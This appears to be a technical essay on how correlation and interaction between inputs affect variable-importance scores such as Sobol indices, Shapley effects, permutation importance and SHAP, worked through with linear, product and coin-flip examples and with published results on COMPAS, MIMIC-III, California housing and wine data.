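*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) pictures this as two overlapping circles, one for the variance that each input can explain. The first-order index includes the overlap for both inputs, the total index includes it for neither, and the Shapley effect gives half to each. Here x1 and x2 together contribute 3.8 to the variance of f, of which 0.19 belongs to each input alone and 3.42 is the overlap. Each input therefore has a first-order index of 0.19 + 3.42 = 3.61, a total index of 0.19, and a Shapley effect of 0.19 + 1.71 = 1.9.

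The first-order index is the right score for choosing a single input to measure, and the total index is the right one for choosing a single input to discard. Using the total index to discard several inputs at once is a mistake. An analyst who discarded every input that scored below x3 would lose both x1 and x2, which together account for 94% of the variance. Each scores low because its total index assumes the other is kept.

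### Negative correlation makes the effects cancel

Suppose f is a shop's weekly takings, measured from their average, where x1 is the takings from sunglasses, x2 the takings from umbrellas, and 0.5·x3 the takings from batteries, which don't depend on the weather. At r = −0.9, a good week for sunglasses is almost always a bad week for umbrellas. The sum x1 + x2 therefore has a variance of only 0.2, and most of the variation in the total comes from batteries.

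Overlapping circles can't represent this case. x1 and x2 each explain 0.01 alone but add 0.19 after the other, so the overlap would have to be −0.18. Learning that sunglasses had a good week gives almost no information about the total, because umbrellas probably had a bad one. The sunglasses figure is more useful once the umbrella figure is known, because it then shows how closely the two cancelled that week.

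Fixing x1 can change the output a lot even when x1 has a low score. If the shop sold the same amount of sunglasses every week while umbrella sales varied as before, sunglasses sales would no longer offset umbrella sales, and the variance of f would rise from 0.45 to 1.25. None of the three variance-based scores measures this effect, because they are all computed with x1 and x2 correlated.

Whether two inputs reinforce or cancel depends on the signs of their coefficients as well as the sign of r. For f = x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3, the scores at r = 0.9 are the same as those in the table for r = −0.9.

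The independent input, x3, can also appear to change in importance if an analyst reports proportions. Its Shapley effect is 0.25 at every value of r, but this is 6% of the variance at r = 0.9 and 56% at r = −0.9. The share rises because the other inputs contribute less variance, but a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that x3 had become much more influential.

### Why permutation importance does not move

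Shuffling x1 changes each prediction by the difference between the new and old values of x1. The average square of this difference is 2, the same as for independent inputs, because it does not depend on the correlation between x1 and x2.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove the general result. If f is additive and is the best possible predictor of y, the permutation importance of an input is twice the variance of its own term. For a linear f this gives

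permutation importance of xj = 2·βj²·σj².

When x1 is shuffled, x2 can't make up for the loss in a fixed f, even though it carries much of the same information, because its coefficient stays the same. A refitted model could compensate by changing that coefficient. Gregorutti and colleagues find that permutation importance falls as correlation rises, but only because they hold each input's correlation with y fixed, which forces the coefficients to shrink.

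Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the same formula for a linear model fitted by least squares, with sample variances in place of population variances. They also tested it on simulated data with ten inputs, whose true coefficients ranged from 0 to 1.5. Raising the correlation between two of the inputs from 0 to 0.9 left the importance ranks from the linear models unchanged. (It did change the ranks from random forests and neural networks, which had to make predictions for shuffled rows unlike any in their training data.)

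This stability is useful to someone who wants to know how strongly the formula responds to x1. It also means that permutation importance can be far out of proportion to how much the output varies. At r = −0.9, x1 scores 2 although the total variance of f is only 0.45, because shuffling x1 destroys the cancellation.

### A reversal among three correlated inputs

x1 overtakes or falls behind x3 in the table, but it never overtakes x2. This is partly because their coefficients are equal, but correlation wouldn't reverse their order even if the coefficients differed. As with independent inputs, the gap between the two is the same on all three variance-based scores. Here it is

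(b1² − b2²)·(1 − r²).

Correlation shrinks the gap in importance between the two inputs, down to zero at r = 1 or −1, but never reverses their ranking. In a linear model with normal inputs, correlation alone can therefore reverse a ranking only if there are at least three inputs.

If all three inputs are correlated, even an input with very little spread can rank first. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) uses f = x1 + x2 + x3 with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With no correlation, x1 accounts for 3% of the variance and ranks last. If every pair has correlation 0.5, its Shapley effect rises to 17%, but it still ranks last. If x1 instead has a correlation of 0.75 with each of the others, while x2 and x3 have a correlation of only 0.15, x1 ranks first with 46%.

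To test whether this ranking helps reduce the output's uncertainty, they cut the standard deviation of each input by 20%, one at a time. The variance of f started at 2.06, and cutting the standard deviation of x1 lowered it least. The last row of the table below follows from their first-order indices and gives the variance that remains on average once an input's exact value is known.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
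| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley effect, no correlation | 3% | 26% | 71% |
| Shapley effect, x1 strongly correlated with the others | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Var(f) after cutting the input's standard deviation by 20% | 1.95 | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| Var(f) after learning the input's value | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.52 |

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque conclude that Shapley effects can't identify the input whose uncertainty is most worth reducing. This is right if "reducing" means shrinking the spread of one input while the others vary as much as before, as a factory might do by tightening the tolerance on one part. If it means learning an input's value, x1 is by far the best choice, because its value nearly determines the sum of the other two. Iooss and Prieur use the second meaning, since they assume that nobody can change the variance of one correlated input separately from the rest.

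### An input that the model never uses

Now set the coefficient of x2 to zero, so that

f = x1 + 0.5·x3,

and keep the correlation between x1 and x2. The general formulas with b1 = 1 and b2 = 0 give Shapley effects of 1 − r²/2 for x1 and r²/2 for x2. At r = 0.9 the scores are

- x1: 0.595
- x2: 0.405
- x3: 0.25.

The model doesn't use x2, yet x2 ranks above x3, which the model does use. This happens whenever r²/2 is above 0.25, which means |r| is above about 0.71. The sign of r doesn't matter, because a negative correlation is as useful for predicting x1 as a positive one of the same strength.

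This is consistent with the Shapley condition that an input gets zero if it never adds anything to v, because x2 does add something to v. If x2 comes before x1, it explains r² = 0.81 of the variance. If it comes after x1, it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.405.

Researchers disagree about whether this result, called "Shapley's joke", is a defect. In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) write that the score can be valuable for prioritising inputs, since effects that arise through correlation can matter, but is a drawback for finding inputs that are irrelevant to the model. Shapley effects violate the standard for the second task in work on linear regression, the exclusion property, which requires an input with a zero coefficient to have zero importance.

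Several recent papers take the critical view. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) studies a similar linear model with a slightly different Shapley score, under which an unused input gets r²/4. The paper lists this result among the "fundamental problems" that make such scores inappropriate as importance measures. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls it "undesirable" that Shapley effects attribute variance to proxies.

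Owen and Prieur defend the underlying principle with an extreme case, f = 1,000,000·x1 + x2, where x1 always equals 1,000,000·x2. Although x1 has a far larger coefficient and spread than x2, the two inputs get equal Shapley effects. They find this reasonable because f can be written as a function of either input alone.

The two sides are answering different questions. Shapley effects correctly measure what the inputs reveal about the output, but not which inputs f uses. The crude loan model, income + 5 × balance, ignores age, yet age gets a positive Shapley effect if older applicants tend to have larger balances. An auditor would be wrong to take this as evidence that the bank's formula uses age, but could use it to show that age helps predict the score, and the bank could not dismiss that finding by pointing to the formula.

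### Separating use from association

Iooss and Prieur point out that the first-order and total indices already distinguish the two. For the unused x2 at r = 0.9, the first-order index is 0.81 and the total index is 0. A total index of 0 means the other inputs are enough to compute f, so x2 can be informative only through its correlation with them.

If x2 is an exact copy of x1, both have a total index of zero, even in a model that uses both. A zero total index therefore shows that the other inputs determine the output of f in this population, but f may still depend on the input.

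Herin and colleagues propose another way to divide the variance, called proportional marginal effects. For two correlated inputs, the method divides their joint variance in proportion to their total indices, whereas the Shapley effect splits the overlap equally. An input the model doesn't use has a total index of zero, so its share is zero. In the example above, the scores become 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.25 for x3 at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Herin and colleagues exclude exact copies, whose total indices give no basis for dividing the variance.

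This solves the problem of the unused input, but the ranking still depends on r. In the original model, x1 and x2 have equal total indices, so each gets half of their joint variance, or 1 + r. This is the same as the Shapley effect, and x3 still ranks above them at r = −0.9.

The two scores also differ sharply when inputs are nearly identical. At r = 0.999, the Shapley effects of x1 and the unused x2 are almost equal, while the proportional method still gives all the credit to x1. It can do so only because x1 and x2 differ slightly, and f changes with x1 rather than x2. With an exact formula, that slight difference is enough to identify x1 as the input f uses, but with noisy estimates it would be hard to tell which of the two it is.

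Herin and colleagues recommend computing both scores. A positive Shapley effect with a proportional score of zero indicates an input that is informative about f's output but not needed to compute it. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) gives the same advice in a study of the radiation doses that organs receive during CT scans.

A Shapley effect also doesn't show whether an input's score comes from interaction or dependence. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) list this limitation alongside the unused input in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. For example, each input gets 0.5 if f = x1·x2 and the inputs are independent, but each also gets 0.5 if f = x1 and x2 is an exact copy of x1.

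### When the Shapley effect lies between the two indices

In every row of the first table, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur call this the "sandwich effect" and show that it holds for linear models with two normal inputs. This happens because, with two inputs, x1 comes either first or last, so its Shapley effect is halfway between what it adds in those two positions. Owen and Prieur's formula for two inputs implies the same for any function and any distribution with finite variance. The effect still holds after adding an independent x3 in a separate term, as in this section's example.

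Which index is larger depends on the correlation r and the standard deviations of the inputs. For x1 + x2 with equal standard deviations, the total index is larger at every negative r above −1. If x2 has twice the standard deviation of x1, the total index is larger only for r between −0.8 and 0. Below −0.8 the first-order index is larger again, because x1 then predicts x2 well and cancels only part of x2's larger variation.

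With three inputs, an input can also come in the middle, where it may add more than it does in first or last place, even in a linear model. Take f = x2 + x3, where x2 and x3 are independent with variance 1, and let the unused x1 have correlation −0.6 with x2 and 0.6 with x3. x1 works like a noisy measurement of the difference x3 − x2. On its own it gives no information about the sum, so its first-order index is 0, and its total index is 0 because f doesn't use it. But if we already know x2, we can use x1 to estimate x3, which adds 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625 to the variance explained. x1 adds the same amount if we know x3 instead. It is in the middle in a third of the orders, so its Shapley effect is 0.5625/3 = 0.1875, or 9% of the variance of f, even though both indices are zero.

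## When inputs are correlated and also interact

The product of two independent inputs with mean zero is all interaction, while a sum has no interaction, however strongly its inputs are correlated. But most trained models contain interactions, and most data sets contain correlated inputs. The two effects do not simply add up, because correlation changes how much of a model's variance counts as interaction, and an interaction lets correlation between two inputs change the score of a third that is independent of both.

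### How correlation turns an interaction into separate effects

Suppose f = x1·x2, where the inputs are standard normal with correlation r = 0.9. The two inputs usually have the same sign and a similar size, so their product is usually close to both x1² and x2². A sum of squares can therefore approximate the product quite well.

By symmetry, the best sum should treat the two inputs alike, so try g = a·x1² + a·x2² + constant. This is the best additive approximation if the error f − g averages zero at every value of x1 and at every value of x2. (If it averaged something else at some value of x1, adjusting g1 there would reduce the squared error.) Among cases with a given x1, x2 has mean r·x1 and variance 1 − r², so

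E[f | x1] = r·x1²

E[g | x1] = a·x1² + a·(1 − r² + r²·x1²) + constant.

The coefficient of x1² is r in the top line and a(1 + r²) in the bottom one, so a = r/(1 + r²), as König and colleagues derive in an appendix. The variance of f is 1 + r² and the variance of g is 4r²/(1 + r²), which gives

additive share of the variance = 4r²/(1 + r²)².

| r | Coefficient on each square | Additive share | Interaction share |
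| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 99% | 1% |

The identity x1·x2 = ½(x1² + x2²) − ½(x1 − x2)² explains the last row. At high correlation, x1 − x2 is small, so the product nearly equals ½(x1² + x2²). Negative correlations give the same shares, but with a minus sign on the squares.

An additive model would therefore look almost perfect on a population with r = 0.9, and would explain nothing if the correlation disappeared.

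Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that a product is a pure interaction only if its inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Those conditions are not sufficient, because the average of each input must also stay at zero when the other input is known. For example, if x1 is standard normal and x2 = x1² − 1, both inputs have mean zero and they are uncorrelated, yet x1·x2 equals x1³ − x1, a function of x1 alone.

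### Functional ANOVA when inputs are dependent

The method for independent inputs, which defines f1 = E[f | x1] − f0 and the interaction as the remainder, fails when inputs are correlated. For f = x1 + x2 with standard normal inputs and correlation r, E[f | x1] is (1 + r)·x1. The two individual effects then add up to (1 + r)(x1 + x2), so the method gives an interaction term of −r(x1 + x2) even though f has no interaction. At r = 0.5, this term has a variance of 0.75, a quarter of the variance of f.

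The statistician Giles Hooker gave a version in 2007 that avoids this by choosing all the terms together. They must still add up to f, but each interaction term must also be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own inputs. With two inputs, this means

E[f12 | x1] = 0 and E[f12 | x2] = 0.

This is the condition used above to find the value of a. König and colleagues prove that it holds exactly when f0 + f1 + f2 is the best additive approximation of f. For x1 + x2, the separate effects are now x1 and x2 and the interaction is zero, at any correlation between −1 and 1.

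The price is that the separate effects may be correlated with each other, so

Var(f) = Var(f1) + Var(f2) + 2·Cov(f1, f2) + Var(f12).

The covariance belongs to neither input in particular. Anyone who wants one score per input still needs a rule for dividing it.

### Purification

Fitted models rarely come in this form. Even a simple formula can hide its separate effects, since x1 + x2 + x1·x2 is the same function as (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which looks like a bare product. The logical OR of two inputs that are each 0 or 1 has at least three natural forms:

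- OR, with no separate effects
- x1 + x2 − AND
- ½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½·XOR.

These give identical outputs, but someone who read the separate effect of x1 off the formula would get 0, 1 or ½. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, wrote an algorithm that removes this ambiguity for tree-based models, whose predictions are sums of values from tables. They call it purification. It moves values between the tables without changing any prediction:

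1. For each value of x1, average the interaction table over x2. Subtract the average from that row and add it to the separate effect of x1.
2. For each value of x2, average the table over x1. Subtract the average from that column and add it to the separate effect of x2.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the overall average of each separate effect into the constant.

If the model has interactions among three or more inputs, the algorithm starts with the largest groups and works down.

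For AND with two independent fair coins, one pass is enough:

| Interaction table for AND | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After step 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The remainder is an XOR pattern, with one value when the coins match and the opposite value when they differ. OR has the same pattern with opposite signs, so its interaction matches AND's in strength but not direction, although Lengerich and colleagues describe the two as identical. In both functions, each input alone accounts for a third of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third.

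This affects how researchers should interpret simulations. Lengerich and colleagues re-examine an earlier study that tested whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants. One of its data generators, "interaction only", was a product of two variants. Purifying it with uniform weights showed that it also had separate effects. The "synergistic" generator had the same interaction but separate effects three times as large, so the study varied the separate effects while barely changing the interaction.

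The averages in steps 1 and 2 depend on the input distribution because they are weighted by how common each combination is. Suppose the coins match 75% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.5. The row for x1 = 1 now initially averages 0.75 instead of 0.5, because x2 is usually 1 as well. Correcting the columns also changes the row averages, so the algorithm has to alternate between rows and columns. The leftover averages shrink from 0.19 to 0.09 to 0.05, and the table settles at 0.125 where the coins match and −0.375 where they differ. The interaction's share of the variance of AND falls from 33% to 20%. If the coins instead differ 75% of the time, the share rises from 33% to 43%.

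Lengerich and colleagues state that the leftover averages at least halve with each iteration. That seems too optimistic for strongly correlated inputs, since with two coins whose correlation is 0.9, the averages would shrink by only 10% per iteration. But the algorithm is fast in practice, and in tests on random tables it moved almost everything in the first iteration.

### What changing the weights did on real data

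Lengerich and colleagues compared three ways to weight combinations of inputs: equally, by their frequency in the training data, and by a mixture of the two.

The paper's first case was COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending and guides bail decisions in the United States. Models trained on defendants from Broward County, Florida, predicted both actual reoffending and the COMPAS score. The strength of the separate effects varied considerably with the weighting. The paper reports in one place that their signs also changed occasionally, but in another that they did not change.

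The clearest sign differences came from the type of model, not the weighting. Boosted trees with a single split each cannot represent interactions, and they gave many inputs the opposite sign from other additive models. After purification, boosted trees with two splits each agreed much better with those models. An auditor comparing the single-split and two-split models could therefore see an input's effect change direction even with the same weighting.

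The other case was MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records used to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. In a model that fits separate effects first and adds interactions afterwards, the curve for age hardly changed under purification, so the weighting made little difference to it. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, did change, because that input has many interactions, and its shape near a value of 50 depended on the weighting. For boosted trees with two splits, even the age curve could change with the weighting.

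These are differences between plotted curves, so they don't measure how often a new weighting would change the ranking of the inputs. They do suggest looking at the inputs with the most interactions, whose importance could change the most. Lengerich and colleagues think the weights should come from the true data distribution, but that distribution is hard to estimate, and uniform weights give full weight to combinations of values that no patient could have.

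### Explicit formulas

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the back-and-forth averaging with a formula that works for categorical inputs under any dependence. The formula is built from patterns of plus and minus signs, divided by the probability of each combination. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the interaction term must be proportional to 1/p(x1, x2), positive where the inputs match and negative where they differ. Each row and column then averages to zero, because weighting the entries by their probabilities cancels the division and leaves equal amounts with opposite signs. In the example with matching coins, the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) are a third as common as the others, so their entries are three times as large in magnitude.

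It follows that, for two such inputs,

Var(f12) = D² / (1/p00 + 1/p01 + 1/p10 + 1/p11),

where D = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0), and p01 is the probability that x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. D depends only on the model and the denominator only on the population. The denominator is smallest, at 16, when all four combinations are equally common. If even one combination is very rare, its reciprocal is huge and the interaction's variance is close to zero, however large D is.

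If one combination never occurs, the split is no longer unique. Separate effects can reproduce f exactly on the three combinations that occur, so the interaction term is optional. If x1 always equals x2, the separate effects are arbitrary too, because the whole effect can be assigned to either input. The algorithm of Ferrere and colleagues goes through the inputs in order and skips any term that adds nothing new. They tested it on f = sign(x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3), where x3 is an exact copy of x2. The algorithm gave x2 an effect and x3 none. Listing x3 before x2 would have reversed their ranking.

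The share of a model's output variance that the inputs' separate effects can reproduce varies widely between data sets. For a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms, they reproduced essentially all of it. For a model that classifies poker hands, they reproduced only 0.3%, which makes sense, since the value of a card depends on the rest of the hand.

For continuous inputs, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give a similar construction in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, using polynomials divided by the density of the inputs. It requires every input to have a bounded range, with no region inside those ranges where the density is near zero. Normal inputs don't meet these requirements, but the terms for x1·x2 are easy to derive by hand, as above. On six real data sets, separate effects and pairs of inputs together reproduced more than 80% of the variance of every model tried. On one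 of these, a superconductor data set with 81 inputs, separate effects alone reproduced 86% to 89%. The method for estimating the terms is only a proof of concept so far, and there is no theory of how its error shrinks as the data grow.

### An independent input that takes first place

In an additive model, the Shapley effect of an input that is independent of the others never changes, whatever the correlations among the rest. An interaction removes this protection. Iooss and Prieur study

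f = x1 + x2·x3,

where the inputs are normal with mean zero, x1 and x3 have correlation r, and x2 is independent of both. Set Var(x1) = 1 and Var(x2)·Var(x3) = 1.8. The variance of f is then 2.8 at every r, so the scores can only change through the way this total is shared out. Their formulas give

Shapley effect of x1 = 1 − 0.2r²

Shapley effect of x2 = 0.9 + 0.3r²

Shapley effect of x3 = 0.9 − 0.1r².

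| | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, r = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, r = 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| x3, r = 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| x1, r = 0.8 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.872 |
| x2, r = 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.092 |
| x3, r = 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.648 | 0.836 |

x1 ranks first when r = 0, but x2 overtakes it once |r| passes about 0.45, although neither the model nor the distribution of x2 has changed.

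The extra credit for x2 comes from the order x1, x2, x3. Without correlation, learning x2 after x1 explains no additional variance, because x2 multiplies x3, which averages zero. At r = 0.8, x3 can be predicted well from x1, so learning x2 helps predict the product x2·x3 and adds 1.8 × 0.64 = 1.152 to the variance explained. The contributions of x2 in the other five orders don't change, so its Shapley effect rises by 1.152/6 = 0.192.

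The other two scores change for two reasons. First, x1 can stand in for x3 in the product, which moves 0.192 from x3 to x1 and another 0.192 from x3 to x2. Second, x3 can stand in for x1 in the sum, which moves r²/2 = 0.32 from x1 to x3. Overall, x1 loses 0.128.

So x1 and x2 gain equal importance from the interaction, and x2 ends up more important because x1 also loses some importance to x3. This happens when r² exceeds 2 − V, where V is the variance of x2·x3. If V is 1 or less, x2 can't be more important than x1 at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

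The first-order and total indices show no such reversal. x1 has the highest first-order index at every r, and x2 always has the highest total index, tied with x3 when r = 0. At r = 0.8, the Shapley effect of x3 is higher than both of its indices, again because of what x3 adds in the middle position. When x3 comes after x2 alone, it adds 2.44, because it completes the product and also predicts x1.

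### Interaction and dependence that cancel

Correlation and interaction can also mask each other, as in the earlier example x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2 with correlation 0.5. Each input alone explains half the variance, just as in x1 + x2 with independent inputs, so any score computed from v is the same for both models once it is divided by Var(f).

König and colleagues designed a method called DIP, for "disentangling interactions and dependencies", to tell such cases apart. Write g1 and g2 for the separate effects in the best additive approximation, and h for the interaction that remains. Then

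v({1, 2}) = v({1}) + v({2}) + Var(h) − dependence,

dependence = Var(E[g1 | x2]) + Var(E[g2 | x1]) + 2·Cov(g1, g2).

The two variances in the lower line measure how well each input predicts the other's effect. They are never negative, so they can only reduce what the inputs explain together relative to what they explain separately. The covariance is negative when the two effects tend to offset each other, and if it is large enough in magnitude, dependence adds to the total instead of reducing it.

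At a correlation of 0.5, the product term in the model with √6 has a variance of 6 × 1.25 = 7.5. Interaction makes up 36% of that variance, so Var(h) = 0.36 × 7.5 = 2.7. The dependence is also 2.7, with 0.74 from the two variances and 1.96 from the covariance.

The table compares this with a plain sum and with two variants of the earlier exam example. In the original example, homework and ten hours of study match for 75% of students. One variant replaces the study hours with attending a review session, which matches homework for only 25% of students because those who did the homework tend to skip the session.

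| Model and inputs | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction | Dependence | Var(f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2, independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2, correlation 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 | +2.7 | −2.7 | 10.5 |
| 4 × homework + 2 × review session | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 3 |
| 8 × (homework OR ten hours of study) | 9 | 9 | +3 | −6 | 15 |

The review session adds two points for anyone who attends, but knowing only that a student attended doesn't help predict the result, because students who attend are also more likely to have missing homework.

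Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but it doesn't require an especially contrived example. For x1 + x2 + c·x1·x2 with correlation r between the inputs, the effects of correlation and interaction cancel when c² = 2r(1 + r)/(1 − 3r²). Some value of c satisfies this for every correlation between 0 and about 0.58. Above that, no interaction is strong enough, because correlation turns too much of the product into separate effects of x1 and x2.

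König and colleagues also construct three models with the same input distribution. In each model, x1 alone explains 70% of the variance and x2 alone explains 30%, so the first-order indices, total indices and Shapley effects, as proportions of the variance, are the same in all three. But the interaction shares, calculated with the formula for Var(h), are 0%, 10% and 27%.

The correlation between the inputs can't replace the dependence term either. In another of their examples, two inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99 that share their first digit and have independent last digits, which gives them a correlation of 0.99. If f is the sum of the last digits, the dependence term is zero, because f doesn't depend on the shared first digit.

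### Housing and wine

With more than two inputs, DIP compares each input with all the others combined. For the best possible predictor, an input's LOCO score is then what the input explains alone, plus its interaction with the others, minus its dependence with them. The decomposition takes three extra model fits per input.

König and colleagues applied it to the median house prices of 20,433 Californian districts in 1990. Longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores. Most of each score came from interaction, since neither coordinate is much use without the other. Ocean proximity and income are both useful predictors alone, but they had low scores because the other inputs carry much of the same information. Someone who saw only the LOCO ranking might conclude that income hardly matters to house prices.

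Lengerich and colleagues had already found an interaction between latitude and longitude in a model of California housing prices. Before purification, the interaction table showed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean. High prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco caused this error, which disappeared once purification moved the separate effects of latitude and longitude out of the table.

In a data set of 6,496 wines, dependence instead raised the score of residual sugar. Its LOCO score for predicting quality was among the highest, even though its correlation with quality was only −0.03. Sweeter wines are denser (correlation 0.55), and denser wines tend to get lower ratings. Among wines of similar density, the average correlation between sugar and quality was 0.17. By contrast, citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own, but its LOCO score was near zero, mainly because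 it overlaps with volatile acidity.

The amount of interaction also depends on which other inputs the analysis includes. When König and colleagues paired residual sugar with one other input at a time, interactions played a larger part than when they compared it with all the others together. With only two inputs, the model needed an interaction to capture what the missing inputs would have explained.

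## Removing an input: marginal, conditional and baseline explanations of one prediction

SHAP applies the Shapley formula to a single prediction. In the earlier loan example, it split an applicant's 20-point shortfall equally between income and balance, based on how the expected score changed as each input was revealed.

A trained model can't run on half a row, so any hidden inputs have to be replaced with something. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers have chosen these replacements in several ways, with very different results. Shapley's theorem doesn't settle the choice, because it gives the only acceptable way to divide up v but doesn't specify what v should be.

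### Three ways to fill in a removed input

Suppose we know that the applicant earns $50,000 and have removed the balance. Here x is the applicant's row, X is a row drawn at random from the population, S is the set of known inputs, and −S is the set of all other inputs.

Marginal removal ignores the known values when it fills in the rest:

v(S) = E[ f(xS, X−S) ].

We keep the applicant's income and replace their balance with that of a random applicant, regardless of that person's income. If the average balance is $6,000, the expected score is 50 + 5 × 6 = 80.

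Conditional removal uses only values that go with the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(xS, X−S) | XS = xS ].

Now we borrow the balance only from applicants who also earn $50,000. If they hold $5,000 on average, the expected score is 75.

Baseline removal uses one fixed row b, which the analyst picks in advance:

v(S) = f(xS, b−S).

If the baseline balance is zero, the score is 50.

Marginal scores are the average of the baseline scores computed with each row of the data as b. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that marginal and conditional removal agree when the inputs are independent, so the choice between them matters only when inputs are dependent.

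### An unused input that ranks first

Let the model be f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2. Both inputs are standard normal and their correlation is 0.9. We want to explain the prediction at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.5. The output there is 1 and the average output is 0, so we have a difference of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

When only x2 is known, marginal removal draws x1 from the whole population, where its average is 0. Conditional removal draws x1 only from cases with x2 = 1.5, where its average is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

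| Removal | v(nothing) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1.35 | 1 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The conditional scores are averages over the two orders:

score of x1 = ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1.35)] = 0.325

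score of x2 = ½ × [(1.35 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.675.

So the unused input gets twice the credit of the only input the model uses. When x2 comes first, it raises the expected output to 1.35, and adding x1 then lowers it to 1, which reduces x1's credit.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for a linear model that ignores one of its two inputs. Here the formula assigns 0.45·x2 to the unused input and x1 − 0.45·x2 to the other, so the ranking changes from row to row. At (1, 0) the unused input gets 0, and at (1, 1) it gets 0.45 and ranks second.

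Points like (1, 1.5) are common. Ranked by absolute value, x2 comes first whenever x1 lies between 0 and 0.9·x2, which happens in 36% of cases. For a positive correlation r, this share is arcsin(r)/π, which approaches half as r approaches 1. Averaged over the population, the absolute scores are 0.50 for x1 and 0.36 for x2. A global ranking would therefore put x1 first and hide that x2 comes first in more than a third of the individual rankings.

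### Marginal removal still depends on the distribution

It's tempting to conclude that marginal scores describe the model alone. They don't, because the removed inputs still have to come from somewhere. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, state the formula for a linear model:

marginal score of xj = βj × (xj − μj),

where βj is the coefficient and μj is the average of xj in the population. The correlations don't appear, but the averages do. For f = x1 + x2 at the point (1, 1.5), the scores are 1 and 1.5 if both averages are zero. If the average of x2 is 1 instead, they are 1 and 0.5, and the ranking has reversed.

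Sundararajan and Najmi regard a similar case as a defect. They take f = x1 + x2 with independent inputs that are each 1 or 2, where x1 is 2 with probability p and x2 is 2 with probability q. At (2, 2) the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p = q, even though f is symmetric in the inputs and their values are equal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the scores should differ, because the value farther from its average moves the prediction farther from the average prediction. I think they are right, since the scores divide up the prediction's deviation from its average.

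Once the model has interactions, correlation affects marginal scores too. Marginal removal breaks the link between known and removed inputs, but it keeps the links among the removed ones. Take

f = x1·x2 + 0.6·x3,

where each input is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and x3 is independent of the others. Consider the prediction at (1, 1, 1). x3 gets 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. If x1 and x2 are independent, their product averages 0.25, so they share a gain of 0.75 and get 0.375 each. If x1 and x2 always match, the product averages 0.5, so they share a gain of 0.5 and get 0.25 each. x3 moves from last place to first. Neither f nor the distribution of any single input has changed, and the removal is marginal throughout.

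### Sundararajan and Najmi's objections to conditional removal

Their simplest example is f = y², in data that also contain an unused input x. Nearly all rows are (x, y) = (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and one rare row is (5, 5). The output at the rare row is 25 and the average is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to explain. Conditional removal gives x and y 11.25 each, because x = 5 occurs only in the rare row, so knowing x is enough to determine the output.

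If the analyst drops x from the list of inputs, y gets the full 22.5. Conditional scores can therefore change when someone adds or deletes a column that the model never uses.

Rare values cause a more general problem when an analyst computes conditional averages directly from the rows of a data set. Continuous measurements seldom repeat exactly. If each of a row's values is unique in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that row to average over. The first input fixed therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every input the same score, whatever the model is.

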